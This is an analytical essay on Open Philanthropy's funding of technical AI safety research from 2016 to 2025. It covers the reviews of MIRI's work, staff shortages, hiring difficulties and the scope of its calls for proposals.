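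Both external reviewers of the "Asymptotic Convergence" paper thought it added little, but they agreed much less on the details. One said that an expert such as a junior professor could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need another month or two for a correct write-up. The other thought that any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive them in a day or two. One knew of no other work on unbounded delays, while the other listed earlier papers whose results already covered them. These are fairly factual questions about a single paper, and Open Philanthropy had chosen both reviewers for relevant expertise. If it had consulted only one of them, it would have had a rather different picture of the paper's place in the literature.

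The advisors' reviews focused on relevance. One advisor doubted that the problem in the Fallenstein and Kumar paper would ever arise, because real AI systems would probably reason by rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped. If developers did build AI systems that worked by proving theorems, they would probably do so much later, and there would be easier ways round the difficulty. Another advisor was also sceptical but thought that anyone who considered the matter settled had probably not engaged seriously with the case in favour.

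The advisor who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" objected that the paper was about eventual perfection rather than safety. The advisor argued that a system can miss a pattern and still be safe if it knows how uncertain it is, while a system could be dangerously overconfident at any particular moment and still meet MIRI's conditions, as long as it would eventually correct itself. The advisor preferred research such as a recent fix to Q-learning, a common method of training AI systems by trial and error that tends to overestimate how well things will turn out. The advisor also thought it very possible that they had misunderstood MIRI's result.

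More expert time sometimes helped. After talking to the other reviewers, the advisor who reviewed "Asymptotic Convergence" added a new argument for the whole line of research. The advisor argued that developers often go wrong because they give a system too narrow a range of possible explanations for what it sees. If they gave it a much wider range, it wouldn't have enough computing power to consider them all properly, but a theory of reasoning with limited computation might make that problem manageable. The advisor had not appreciated this connection before the discussion, but still rated the paper between "less promising than usual" and "no special claim to relevance".

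### MIRI's predictions and Soares's reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published the probabilities he had given for how external reviewers would react:

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% | 65% | 10% | The one external reviewer admired it |
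| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither external reviewer was impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both thought it added little |

Soares was mostly right, although he underrated the paper that did best. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, but a reviewer found several gaps in the main proof of "Asymptotic Convergence". Soares conceded that the proof was a bit lax, and a colleague published clarifications.

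Open Philanthropy reports that MIRI warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be so whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is true, the reviews are very weak evidence about whether MIRI had made progress. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time when MIRI had made progress and 90% of the time when it had not, a funder who initially thought there was a 50% chance of progress should only drop to about 47% after unimpressed reviews.

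A group doing poor work could say the same, and probably would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, did give a reason to believe the claim. He expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores, which reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem would think they could have come up with themselves. When MIRI's mathematics looked hard, he thought, it was usually because the researchers were still confused. If he was right, asking professors how difficult the results were was nearly useless. But that leaves a funder with almost no evidence except the opinions of people who have already spent years on the problem, most of whom chose to do so because they believed in it.

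Soares accepted much of the criticism, agreeing with nearly all of one of the harshest reviews and admitting that "Inductive Coherence" lacked natural examples. He did not think the slowness of the paper's doubly exponential algorithm mattered, because it improved on existing theories of ideal reasoning, which could not be computed at all.

Soares thought a reviewer had missed something in the paper in at least one place. The reviewer had asked why MIRI did not use a standard method that averages several forecasters and gives more weight to those with good records. Soares replied that the method fails on an example in the paper. In the example, outcomes arrive in longer and longer batches. A single coin toss decides every outcome in a batch, and nobody sees any of them until the batch is over. The latest batch is so long that it outweighs all the others. If its coin came up heads, the method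 confidently predicts heads for the next batch, although the right forecast is 50%.

Soares told the advisor who expected AI systems to use rules of thumb that a rule of thumb which approximates something unworkable probably won't work either. He thought research like the Q-learning fix was worthwhile, but that machine learning researchers would do it without MIRI. He attributed most of the gap to two larger disagreements, which had little to do with theorems. He was more pessimistic than the advisors about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

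More conversation might have helped settle those disagreements, but proofreading would not have. Soares thought it had already been hard to convey his "inchoate mathematical intuitions". He later said that the summary Dewey wrote of his understanding midway through the process revealed many misunderstandings, for which Soares blamed himself. So Dewey spent part of his 100 hours finding out what MIRI's position was. Conceptual work takes longer to evaluate for this reason, and a grantmaker looking at a set of experiments would mostly avoid the problem.

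### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on Agent Foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research the funder might support. Its advisors thought the output they had seen was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years after the review, deep learning still underlies the leading AI systems.

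The larger grant would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy turned it down primarily because of these reservations about the research, and did not say it had run out of time to investigate. The refusal seems to reflect doubt about the value of the work, which reviewers had read closely.

Still, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, with a strong chance of renewal. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest it had received. Open Philanthropy valued MIRI's early writing on how to give AI systems the right aims, and thought funding it would bring more people and a wider variety of ideas into the field. It also hoped that the machine learning programme might turn out better. MIRI was ready to spend the money, and other funders were unlikely to provide it. Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million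 a year, and chose a figure that would signal its attitude accurately. The amount was also roughly what it expected to give good academic groups.

Open Philanthropy also gave the grant because it was unsure of its own judgement. It called its conclusion about the agenda's potential "particularly tentative" and said that clearly qualified evaluators were hard to find. Christiano, who had been thinking about these topics longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. In the medical experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, by contrast, the reviewers closest to a subject gave it the lowest scores. Christiano might have seen something that the others missed, or he might have already liked the approach, which would explain why he had worked with MIRI. So few people could judge relevance that one more advisor could have raised or lowered the grant, depending on whether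 they agreed with Christiano or with the others.

Dewey explained his doubts more fully in 2017. He thought there was about a 25% chance that theories of this sort would apply to advanced AI. He found no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The agenda also had few strong supporters among AI researchers. For these reasons, he thought there was about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help if researchers did little else. He lowered this to about 10% after considering the alternatives. He was particularly hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which he thought would leave little for MIRI's theory to add.

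A 10% chance of significantly helping to make AI safe is worth a lot of money, and Dewey was keen to fund some of this research. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the agenda was more important than it looked, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth. He also thought the research did less than other safety research to bring new people into the field.

His comments on staff time count against the idea that a shortage of grantmakers hurts theory most. He said MIRI could expand if it had more money, whereas in his experience technical safety work in general also needed significant staff time. Once someone had done the hard work of understanding MIRI, giving it another million dollars was easy. Building up research in university machine learning departments took much longer, because the funder had to find people and interest them in the problem.

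### One favourable review

Open Philanthropy had planned a more thorough reassessment after two years. Instead, in October 2017, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It attributes its decision to give more, sooner than expected, largely to two developments.

One development was a very positive review of logical induction, the result that the external reviewers had not seen in 2016. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom both the field generally and at least one of the funder's close advisors regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met all these criteria as fully and was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The other development was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

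The new grant came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the old rate of $500,000. Over three years, the increase was worth $2.25 million. We can't divide that between the two reasons for it, but one expert's opinion of one result probably accounts for a good part. This is the strongest evidence in the episode for a shortage of evaluators, because if one more reader can make that much difference, the funder had too few readers of the right kind.

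One reason to be careful with the new review is that a funder that keeps asking experts will eventually find an enthusiast. If each expert had an independent 10% chance of loving MIRI's work whatever its quality, the chance of finding at least one enthusiast among 13 would be about 75%. The review deserved more weight than this calculation suggests, because Open Philanthropy's criteria were much stricter and logical induction was a stronger result than the earlier papers. But Open Philanthropy relied heavily on the reviewer's standing, and it does not say in its account that the reviewer had answered the advisors' objections.

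On balance, the advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It had become more confident only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy also said that it wouldn't generally make a comparable grant to a research group based on such a review alone, and that it was swayed by MIRI's thoughtfulness, unusual perspective and shared values too. The review therefore led it to increase a grant that it already had other reasons to make. Hiring more theorists in 2016 might have brought the increase forward by a year, but MIRI had not yet written up the result that led to it, and the advisors' main objection remained.

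### Grants set by committee

In 2019 Open Philanthropy changed how it decided MIRI's grants. MIRI (2019) announced that its new two-year grant of $2,112,500 was among the first made by a small committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisors. Open Philanthropy increased the grant to $2,652,500 that November.

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains the procedure. Committee members read material from several large grantees and met to discuss them. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it, and the funder averaged the proposals. This made decisions less dependent on any one person while still letting an enthusiastic member raise the average. If nine members proposed $1 million for a group and one proposed $6 million, the group would get $1.5 million, rather than the $1 million it would get under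 a majority vote.

Open Philanthropy admitted that it had struggled to understand these organisations well enough to oversee them properly, given how much of their funding it supplied. It added that other donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations. Some of these grantees did no theoretical research, so the lack of time for close evaluation evidently affected other kinds of work too.

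The committee was generous to MIRI. In 2020 it set the size of a two-year grant at $7,703,750. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets. In 2017 MIRI had reported that Open Philanthropy was open to giving more only if it would be supplying no more than half of MIRI's funding.

Open Philanthropy mentions no new review of the research in its short write-ups of the 2019 and 2020 grants. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the 2019 grant, it says that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and it repeated this in 2020. The committee may have known a great deal about MIRI's recent work, but Open Philanthropy publicly described nothing like the scrutiny of 2016 for these much larger grants.

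Open Philanthropy recommended about $14.6 million in general support for MIRI across the four grants, and the committee set the size of about 71% of that. The total overstates spending on theory because some of the money went to workshops, fellowships and internships. Still, a funder short of evaluation time gave a great deal of money to a theory group whose main agenda had failed to convince the advisors. MIRI's reputation and long relationship with the funder, which an unknown theorist would have lacked, helped make that possible. Dewey, who had spent the most time trying to understand MIRI's work, later left.

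## Open Philanthropy's one-person technical safety team, 2022 to 2023

Dewey left Open Philanthropy in 2021, as did Nick Beckstead, who had led the MIRI investigation, and Catherine Olsson, who also worked on technical grants. For about two years afterwards, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety research, had at most one person whose main job was to fund technical work, and for part of that time it had nobody.

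Ajeya Cotra (2023) gives the history in a footnote to *New roles on my team*, which advertised jobs on the technical safety team she led. She joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 and spent six years there as a researcher, working on questions such as when very capable AI might arrive.

| Period | Who made technical safety grants |
|---|---|
| From 2015 | Daniel Dewey led the programme |
| By about 2019 | Dewey and Olsson |
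| By 2020 or 2021 | Beckstead, managing Dewey and Olsson, with half of Asya Bergal's time |
| After the departures of 2021 | Holden Karnofsky (larger grants) and Bergal (smaller ones), with nobody in overall charge |
| From late 2022 | Cotra |
| From October 2023 | Cotra and Max Nadeau |

In the interim, Karnofsky handled grants such as those to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Bergal ran a fellowship for PhD students and a request for proposals that Beckstead had started. Then Karnofsky moved on to other projects, and Bergal moved full-time to the capacity-building team, which helps people enter the field.

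By October 2023 Karnofsky no longer approved grants, so none of the three staff members who had spent a day discussing MIRI with the advisors was still deciding which technical work to fund. Dewey presumably took much of what he had learned about MIRI's theory with him when he left. Staff departures also hurt empirical grantmaking, but a successor can at least read the results of the grants.

Open Philanthropy (2023) announced that its total staff had nearly doubled in 2022 and that it had added more than 30 people so far in 2023. When Cotra wrote her post, the capacity-building team had eight people, and the biosecurity and AI governance teams had five each. The technical safety team had consisted only of Cotra until Nadeau joined the week before.

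### Fifty grants in six weeks

Cotra started making grants because of the emergency created when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and its charitable Future Fund shut down. Beckstead, who had left Open Philanthropy, was running the fund. According to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, it had made around $100 million of grants since February.

Hundreds of people were now waiting for money that might never arrive, or worrying that they would have to return what they had received. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for replacement funding in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. It promised to use the same standard as for other grants, but expected its funding bar to rise and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications.

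Cotra later told 80,000 Hours that she had made 50 grants in about six weeks, having never made one before. If she worked 50 hours a week and did nothing else, she had about six hours for each grant. Most of the grants went to technical researchers, often academics, who typically studied interpretability or how to stop hostile inputs from making a model misbehave. Cotra said the speed meant she couldn't look very deeply into any particular project.

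Six hours is enough to check someone's publications and ask a colleague about them, but hardly enough to understand an unfamiliar theory. A respected theorist could still have done well in this process, but an unknown one with a difficult idea would have needed someone Cotra trusted to understand it already.

Funding was also uncertain that winter. Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* announced a pause on most new funding in its "longtermist" programmes, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and field-building work. The exceptions were mainly urgent grants that looked very likely to clear its funding bar. The pause ended in late January 2023, around the time Cotra finished most of the emergency work. A theorist who heard nothing from Open Philanthropy in December may have been waiting for it to decide how much it could spend, in which case more grantmakers would have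 helped only a little.

### What Cotra had no time to do

In September 2023, some people were asking why it was so hard to get funding for new AI safety organisations. Cotra replied that AI safety was a top priority for Open Philanthropy and that it wanted to spend more, but that its shortage of people to evaluate proposals was even worse for technical proposals than for other kinds. She was still the only person there who mainly funded technical research. Since the FTX emergency, she had spent much of her time renewing existing grants and considering opportunities referred by Open Philanthropy's advisors.

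Cotra had chosen not to launch an open call for applications because she couldn't have kept up with the replies. Open Philanthropy gave the same reason when it advertised jobs on her team, and said it would like to open a form for PhD funding and calls in particular research areas. Cotra also said in her October post that she had not had time to get to know academics who might work on safety.

She wrote that a well-staffed team would keep up substantive relationships with the most promising 5% to 30% of current and potential grantees, and with important people who did not need grants, such as safety researchers at AI companies. It would hear about most plausible new applicants and give real thought to a large fraction of them. It would also follow up on its large grants to find out what they had produced. She described her own team as "absolutely nowhere near" this, and guessed that it knew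 its field considerably less well than the capacity-building and biosecurity teams knew theirs.

Without an open call, applicants depended on existing grants and referrals. This was as bad for a machine learning professor with a good experiment but no contacts in AI safety as it was for theorists the advisors didn't know. Early-career theorists could also apply to the capacity-building team, which had eight people and ran open calls. That team sometimes paid for people to develop their skills, but money for training is a poor substitute for several years of research funding.

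Cotra explained in September that giving an organisation its first money often led to complications that did not arise with academic grants, especially when the founders were young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to do a PhD. Senior staff had not had time to settle on a general policy, so the team had to consider each new organisation at length, which made it more reluctant to consider any. The lack of staff and the doubts about this type of grant made each other worse, but this affected new organisations of all sorts, including ones that would run experiments.

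In announcing its 2023 hiring round, Open Philanthropy said its staff had put off important research, including "deep dives into various technical alignment agendas". This is the best evidence that theory suffered in particular. A funder can support a benchmark (a standard test of what models can do) without settling many arguments about the nature of alignment. But to fund a theoretical agenda on its merits, it must first do something like Dewey's 100 hours of work. If nobody has time for that, it must either trust the theorist's reputation or turn the theorist down.

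More study would not necessarily have led to more theory grants. In the same announcement, Open Philanthropy said it was probably misallocating tens of millions of dollars across its catastrophic-risk programmes, and that more staff time could reveal and correct these mistakes. As an example, it said that correctly finding a $200,000 grant to be worthless does as much good as finding another $200,000 to give away. Some of the theory Open Philanthropy was already funding might have looked worse after a detailed investigation, as MIRI's had in 2016.

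### Giving rose as the team shrank

Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended around $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022, and that she had recommended a similar amount in 2023 by mid-October. She thought the total could "pretty readily double or more" with more people for evaluation, research and administration.

In a footnote to those figures, Cotra said that both years' totals were considerably larger than annual giving in the several years before, although Open Philanthropy had fewer full-time technical safety staff in 2022 and 2023 than between 2015 and 2021. If the number of grantmakers had been the main limit on spending throughout, giving should have fallen when three of them left.

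One reason for the rise is that there was more to fund. Cotra wrote that most of her grants had gone to groups founded since the start of 2021, or to research that had only become practical in the previous couple of years. Better models had made many new experiments possible, and large numbers of technical people had become interested in safety. Theorists benefited from the growing interest but much less from the better models, since they could have written most of their proofs in 2015. Empirical work could therefore take a growing share of the money even if grantmakers judged both kinds of proposal equally quickly.

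Another reason is that Open Philanthropy had never spent very long on most technical grants. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that most decisions between 2015 and 2022 were based on rules of thumb, such as whether somebody was a "cool researcher" who cared about AI safety. She thought this was reasonable because working out how a line of research would help prevent a disaster takes a lot of reading and conversation, and no money goes out in the meantime. Afterwards, the funder will probably still find sensible people on both sides and want to fund a range of approaches. She still wanted to do more of this work herself because it would let her help researchers find the best version of an idea.

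If grantmakers decided most grants by rules of thumb, the long MIRI review was an exception, and theoretical research did not usually lose out because it took more hours to evaluate. It may instead have lost out because someone who has published successful experiments is easier to recognise as a good researcher than someone who has spent three years trying to define agency, although MIRI benefited from its reputation.

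Cotra used similar shortcuts for renewals and for people who already knew the funder. She tried to decide quickly, based on whether the applicant wanted to reduce the risk of AI takeover and had a broadly good research record. She saved deeper thinking for a few new programmes. This was a sensible way for one person to run a large portfolio, but it left little room for a newcomer with an unusual theory.

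If Cotra worked 40 hours a week from January to mid-October 2023, she worked about 1,680 hours and recommended about $15,000 in grants per hour. At that average rate, she could have recommended $900,000 in the 60 hours needed for the hypothetical $100,000 conceptual grant. The comparison is a little biased against theory grants, because large renewals raised her average and there were only so many of them to find. It also counts the hours she spent on hiring and strategy. Even so, a long investigation of a small theory grant would have been hard to justify.

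Favouring large, easy grants over small, difficult ones would also have kept the total up. Cotra's footnote is good evidence that losing staff did not reduce total giving, but theory could still have received a smaller share. She did not break down the $25 million by type of research, so her figures don't show whether theory's share fell.

Cotra's claim that more staff could double the total is plausible. The AI governance team aimed to distribute over $100 million a year, or $20 million for each of its five people, and she had already recommended more than that alone. The total did grow. Open Philanthropy (2025) put technical safety grants at $40 million in 2024 and, after the team expanded, expected more than $130 million in 2025.

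### Why hiring was hard

In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question session about the hiring round, someone asked why it hadn't hired earlier, since its AI teams had been short of people for years. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the governance team, replied that Dewey and Olsson had left to do more direct work, and that it had been hard to find technical people who wanted to concentrate on grantmaking rather than on "more thoroughly technical work". Cotra had begun recruiting soon after she became a grantmaker. In a reply under *New roles on my team*, she added that she had started with a private round once the FTX grants were out of the way, because it was much less work than a public one. Nadeau was hired through that private round.

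Cotra's career illustrates Muehlhauser's point. She later said that if she were starting again, she would probably apply to an AI safety research group instead of Open Philanthropy. A commenter on her post said they would definitely apply to her team if they didn't think they should focus on their own research, which included testing models for dangerous behaviour. The people best able to judge technical work are often doing it. This is as true of experimenters as of theorists, but far more people can judge experiments. The MIRI reviewer estimated that about 20 people could start a project like Fallenstein and Kumar's, which is also a rough guide to how few a funder could hire to assess one.

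Pay was also a problem. In the San Francisco area, Open Philanthropy offered generalists on the technical team about $149,000 to $189,000 a year, including a pension contribution, and a specialist about $189,000. A questioner pointed out that some non-profit groups paid technical safety researchers up to about $400,000, and that the pay range for Bay Area transit police went up to $203,000. Philip Zealley, a recruiter, replied that Open Philanthropy based its salaries on a survey of other large foundations, aimed for the 75th percentile, and did not try to compete with finance or technology companies, but he accepted the comparison with safety researchers. Open Philanthropy had already raised the advertised pay moderately and was planning a separate pay scale for technical staff.

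By about 20 October, three weeks after the first advertisements, only 53 people had applied for all the technical safety jobs combined, and about twice as many had applied to the governance team. Eli Rose, who worked on capacity building, gave these figures and warned that many people apply just before the deadline. Open Philanthropy later moved the deadline from 9 to 27 November. Rose disputed the idea that Open Philanthropy had a long list of nearly equal candidates. In earlier rounds for his own team, it had often seemed that Open Philanthropy would have hired nobody if the best one to three candidates had been unavailable, and he had seen rounds that ended with no hire. Muehlhauser, who had run about four rounds, said much the same.

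Rose's best guess was that the hiring standard had been somewhat too high, though he was not confident. Comparing salaries with grants gives some support to this view. If a $189,000 specialist had enabled the team to make another $25 million of good grants a year, the salary would have been less than 1% of the grants, and the hire would have been worthwhile even if Open Philanthropy had paid several times as much. But a poor grantmaker can waste far more than their salary, and a funder that doesn't yet know what it wants to support has trouble judging who would choose grants well.

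Cotra told 80,000 Hours that her plan for more carefully reasoned grantmaking was still vague, so she had to find people who took to it immediately. She also said she had not been very good at hiring or management. When several people later spent part of their time on one of her calls for proposals, she thought she might have been faster alone. This is fairly common with new managers, but it means a team of four may have much less than four times the evaluation capacity of one person, at least at first.

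### The vacancy for a specialist

One of the jobs was for a senior program associate who would make grants in a single area of technical research. Open Philanthropy's three examples of suitable areas were interpretability, adversarial attacks and defences, and theoretical alignment research, which it described as work that aims "to formally describe and address misalignment". Applicants could propose another area if they could argue that it contained promising research. The specialist had to be able to argue both for and against particular projects, so Open Philanthropy evidently thought generalists might not be able to do this well enough for theory or for the other two areas, which are largely experimental.

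Open Philanthropy does not appear to have announced hiring a theory specialist from this hiring round, and in 2025 it was still advertising for more technical safety specialists. An interpretability expert could equally well have filled the 2023 job. So the round does not clearly show whether hiring a theorist would have led to more grants for theory.

Cotra's stated priorities suggest that such a person would have had some persuading to do. In the question session, Nadeau asked how interested she was in research that might help in ways other than giving AI systems the right aims. She answered that "well over half the value" of the projects Open Philanthropy had funded or would fund in 2023 would come from providing evidence of dangerous capabilities and demonstrating misalignment that emerges in training. Both depend mainly on experiments with trained models. Theory could still have received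 a reasonable amount from the rest, but it would have competed with interpretability and everything else.

Judging by her October post, too, Cotra would probably have spent most of an extra 500 hours on experiments. She listed four examples of unanswered questions that might change what her team funded. One concerned adversarial attacks, another how to tell whether an interpretability technique is promising, and a third how best to build a model that misbehaves on purpose so that researchers can study it. The fourth was whether assistance games, a largely theoretical tradition in which an AI system is unsure what a person wants and has to work it out, had inspired any *empirical* directions that might be useful for language models. When she later found time to develop one programme in depth, she chose tests of what AI agents can do.

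At least one theory-minded researcher had already decided that applying was pointless. This independent researcher, who had been through a training programme for alignment researchers, commented on Cotra's post that they felt "helplessness" at the idea of applying. They saw the alignment problem much as MIRI and the independent theorist John Wentworth did, and did not expect Cotra or Open Philanthropy's leadership to agree.

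The disagreement was about how much people can learn from the behaviour of current AI systems. The researcher argued that all training data reflects the same world, so a system trained on enough of it will become capable in a wide range of situations, but that nothing comparable pushes it towards human values. Training can make the system behave well in situations it has already met, but this may not last once it can plan across many areas at once. Someone who believes this will expect experiments on today's models to reveal little about the systems that matter most, and will want funders to support more theory. A better-staffed review process alone was unlikely to convince Cotra, who expected most of the value of her 2023 grants to come from evidence about models.

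The researcher also suspected that Open Philanthropy selected for people who could justify their decisions clearly and quickly, and so against people who rely on a hard-to-explain sense that they are confused about something important. Cotra's account of her own standards partly supports this. She wanted to be able to answer intelligent critics of each line of research she funded. That standard is admirable but hard for a theorist with a half-formed idea to meet.

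This is only one comment, and the researcher may have been too pessimistic. Two recent recruits to the governance team said in the question session that newcomers could disagree with their managers and influence strategy. Similarly, the remaining leaders doubted Cotra's plan for technical grants but let her try it. However, a junior theory specialist would presumably have worked under Cotra and had to convince her first. If people who doubt they could do so don't apply, a funder sceptical of theory will keep hiring staff who share its scepticism and will still be short of people who can judge whether that scepticism is justified.

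## Requests for proposals and a team of three, 2023 to 2025

Cotra had put off an open call for proposals because she couldn't have kept up with the replies by herself. She and Nadeau launched one soon after he joined her in October 2023. A much broader call followed in 2025, when the team was larger. The scope of these calls strongly influenced which research Open Philanthropy funded.

### How a call saves time

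A request for proposals lets a funder decide once, before anyone applies, whether a subject matters and what a good project on it would look like. Without one, the funder has to answer those questions for each proposal that arrives. A grantmaker can read the background papers on the chosen subject and use that knowledge on every application. Published criteria let the grantmaker reject an ineligible project in a minute or two, and they discourage many people from submitting one. If the funder also sets the form and length of the application, proposals are easier to compare.

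Asking applicants for a short summary first saves the most time. If 400 people each send a five-page proposal that takes 45 minutes to read, reading them all takes 300 hours. If they first send a 300-word summary that takes five minutes to read, and the funder invites 100 of them to send the full proposal, the reading takes about 108 hours.

Writing the call takes time as well. Open Philanthropy credits Cotra with writing most of the 2023 call, two colleagues with helping her draft it, two more with contributing ideas and investigating grants, and 13 people with outside feedback. For the 2025 call, staff wrote a guide that links to hundreds of papers and describes about a hundred possible projects. This work is easier to justify for popular subjects. If one part of a guide takes 40 hours to write, that is 24 minutes per proposal if it attracts 100 proposals, but five hours per proposal if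 it attracts eight. Few people do conceptual alignment work, so a funder short of staff has a reason to leave it out of a call even if each proposal would be quick to read. Somebody on the staff must also know the subject well enough to describe a good project.

### Three calls

Beckstead started the 2021 call for proposals before he left, so it predates the one-person team. He and Bergal invited projects that worked with deep learning systems and fitted one of four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving the human feedback used in training, interpretability, and making AI truthful and honest. Under the last, they suggested that applicants might develop definitions and concepts, provided machine learning researchers could use them, but the call otherwise included little conceptual work.

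Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) puts the recipients' combined funding at $16.6 million. It lists 24 of them, nearly all at universities, by research direction.

Beckstead chose the focus on deep learning when Open Philanthropy still had an experienced team, so a lack of staff is a poor explanation for it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisors thought MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to help if deep learning soon led to transformative AI, and by 2021 deep learning was doing very well.

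The 2023 call was much narrower. Cotra's team wanted benchmarks for language model agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser. To be eligible, a project had to produce a set of tasks and at least one agent's scores on them. Open Philanthropy preferred realistic tasks, the hardest taking a human expert at least a few hours, and scores likely to rise gradually as models improved. Open Philanthropy says it gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 under the call for a benchmark of web tasks done by software engineers, managers and accountants. A companion call for other research on the effects of language models closed after $2 million in grants.

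Neither theorists nor most alignment experimenters could apply for the benchmark funding. The rules excluded projects to build better agents, test whether agents resist attempts to make them misbehave, or measure a model's alignment or values.

| | 2021 call | 2023 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Four directions in research on deep learning | Benchmarks for language-model agents | 21 areas of technical safety research |
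| First stage | Proposal of 2 to 5 pages | Expression of interest | Expression of interest of 300 words |
| Expected grant size | Up to $1 million | $300,000 to $3 million | $50,000 to $5 million |
| Total | $16.6 million awarded | $25 million awarded | About $40 million planned |
| Room for theory | Very little | None | Four of the 21 areas |

### The grants of 2024

In late 2024 a LessWrong user spent a few hours going through Open Philanthropy's grants database and found $28 million in technical safety grants for that year. About $19 million (68%) went to benchmarks and other evaluations of models. The other $9 million went to all other work, including interpretability, robustness and field-building. The user's summary did not list theory separately.

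The user separated policy grants from the rest and then sorted the rest by subject, usually from the name of the grant alone. They admitted that there were "definitely errors". They also found that technical funding other than evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022. A fall of 80% to $9 million implies about $45 million in 2022, but Cotra estimated that year's technical grants at around $25 million in total. The user was probably counting some grants that she wasn't.

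In reply, an Open Philanthropy staff member agreed with most of the analysis and confirmed that many of the year's technical grants came from the benchmark call. They pointed out that the $28 million was not directly comparable with earlier years' totals, because two months of the year remained and some approved grants were not yet on the website. The user worried that evaluations would show when dangerous systems had arrived without preventing anyone from building them. The staff member thought that evidence of what models can do, and how fast they are improving, would make people more willing to pay for safeguards.

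Open Philanthropy later put its technical grants for 2024 at $40 million. If the two totals cover the same kinds of grant, the user missed $12 million. Evaluations would then have received 48% of the funding if none of the missing money went to them, and 78% if all of it did. Either way, a single call for proposals on one subject accounted for a large part of the year's technical funding.

A staff shortage could plausibly hurt theory even if reviewers spend enough time on each theory proposal. A very small team can run only one large call for proposals, so it chooses the subject it values most, and everything else has to rely on renewals and referrals. But interpretability and robustness, which are largely experimental, also had to rely on them. And Cotra chose benchmarks because she thought the world badly needed them, not just because they were easy to judge.

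### Few projects ready to start

Favaloro described the same period in an EA Forum comment. He probably wrote it in the second half of 2024, since he said he had spent the past few months setting up a new technical team to supplement Cotra's work and expected to publish an open call within the next few months. He said grantmakers had been in short supply over the previous year or two, partly because technical people were hard to hire. By the time he wrote the comment, he had recruited some junior grantmakers.

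He remarked that the team had found surprisingly few excellent, "shovel-ready" projects. This is some of the best evidence for a shortage of proposals, because he was about to recruit more grantmakers and had a strong incentive to stress how much good work was going unfunded. But he was talking about technical safety as a whole. If good experimental projects were scarce too, a shortage of proposals doesn't explain why theory in particular would get a small share.

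A project is only shovel-ready if somebody has designed it and found people to do it, and researchers have little reason to do that when no funder has asked for proposals. The response to the 2025 call is therefore a better guide to the supply of projects than the earlier search. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), a hiring post from November, reports substantial interest from researchers throughout the year and more promising proposals than the team could investigate.

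In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel estimates that the team roughly tripled both its headcount and its grants within a year, and that the new grants were about as good per dollar as the old ones. If a shortage of good projects had been the main limit on grantmaking, the extra money should have gone to worse projects. However, Mendel was recruiting when he wrote this, and most of the 2025 grants were too recent for anyone to know what they had achieved.

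### What the 2025 call asked of theorists

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy promised to reply to each 300-word expression of interest within two weeks and to decide within roughly two months of receiving a full proposal. Staff starred eight of the 21 areas as favourites. They marked three with a dagger to indicate a high bar, and encouraged anyone who could choose between areas to avoid those three.

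Open Philanthropy still saw a need for theory. In explaining its aims, it said that many current safety techniques would probably fail on AI systems far more capable than people, and that better techniques seemed to require fundamental research towards a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. It acknowledged in a footnote that such research often takes years or decades to become useful, but thought there might still be enough time.

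Four areas were mainly theoretical or conceptual. Open Philanthropy (2025) sets out what it wanted in each:

| Area | Mark | What the funder wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure | Star | Methods that work when the behaviour is too rare to find by random sampling |
| Theory of inductive biases (why training favours some solutions over others) | None | Realistic assumptions, and checks that real neural networks don't commonly violate the claims |
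| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | Dagger | Deep engagement with earlier arguments, and a record of clear writing or of progress on hard philosophical problems |
| New "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence | Dagger | A record of progress in a field with little feedback, and a strong case that the central problems are tractable |

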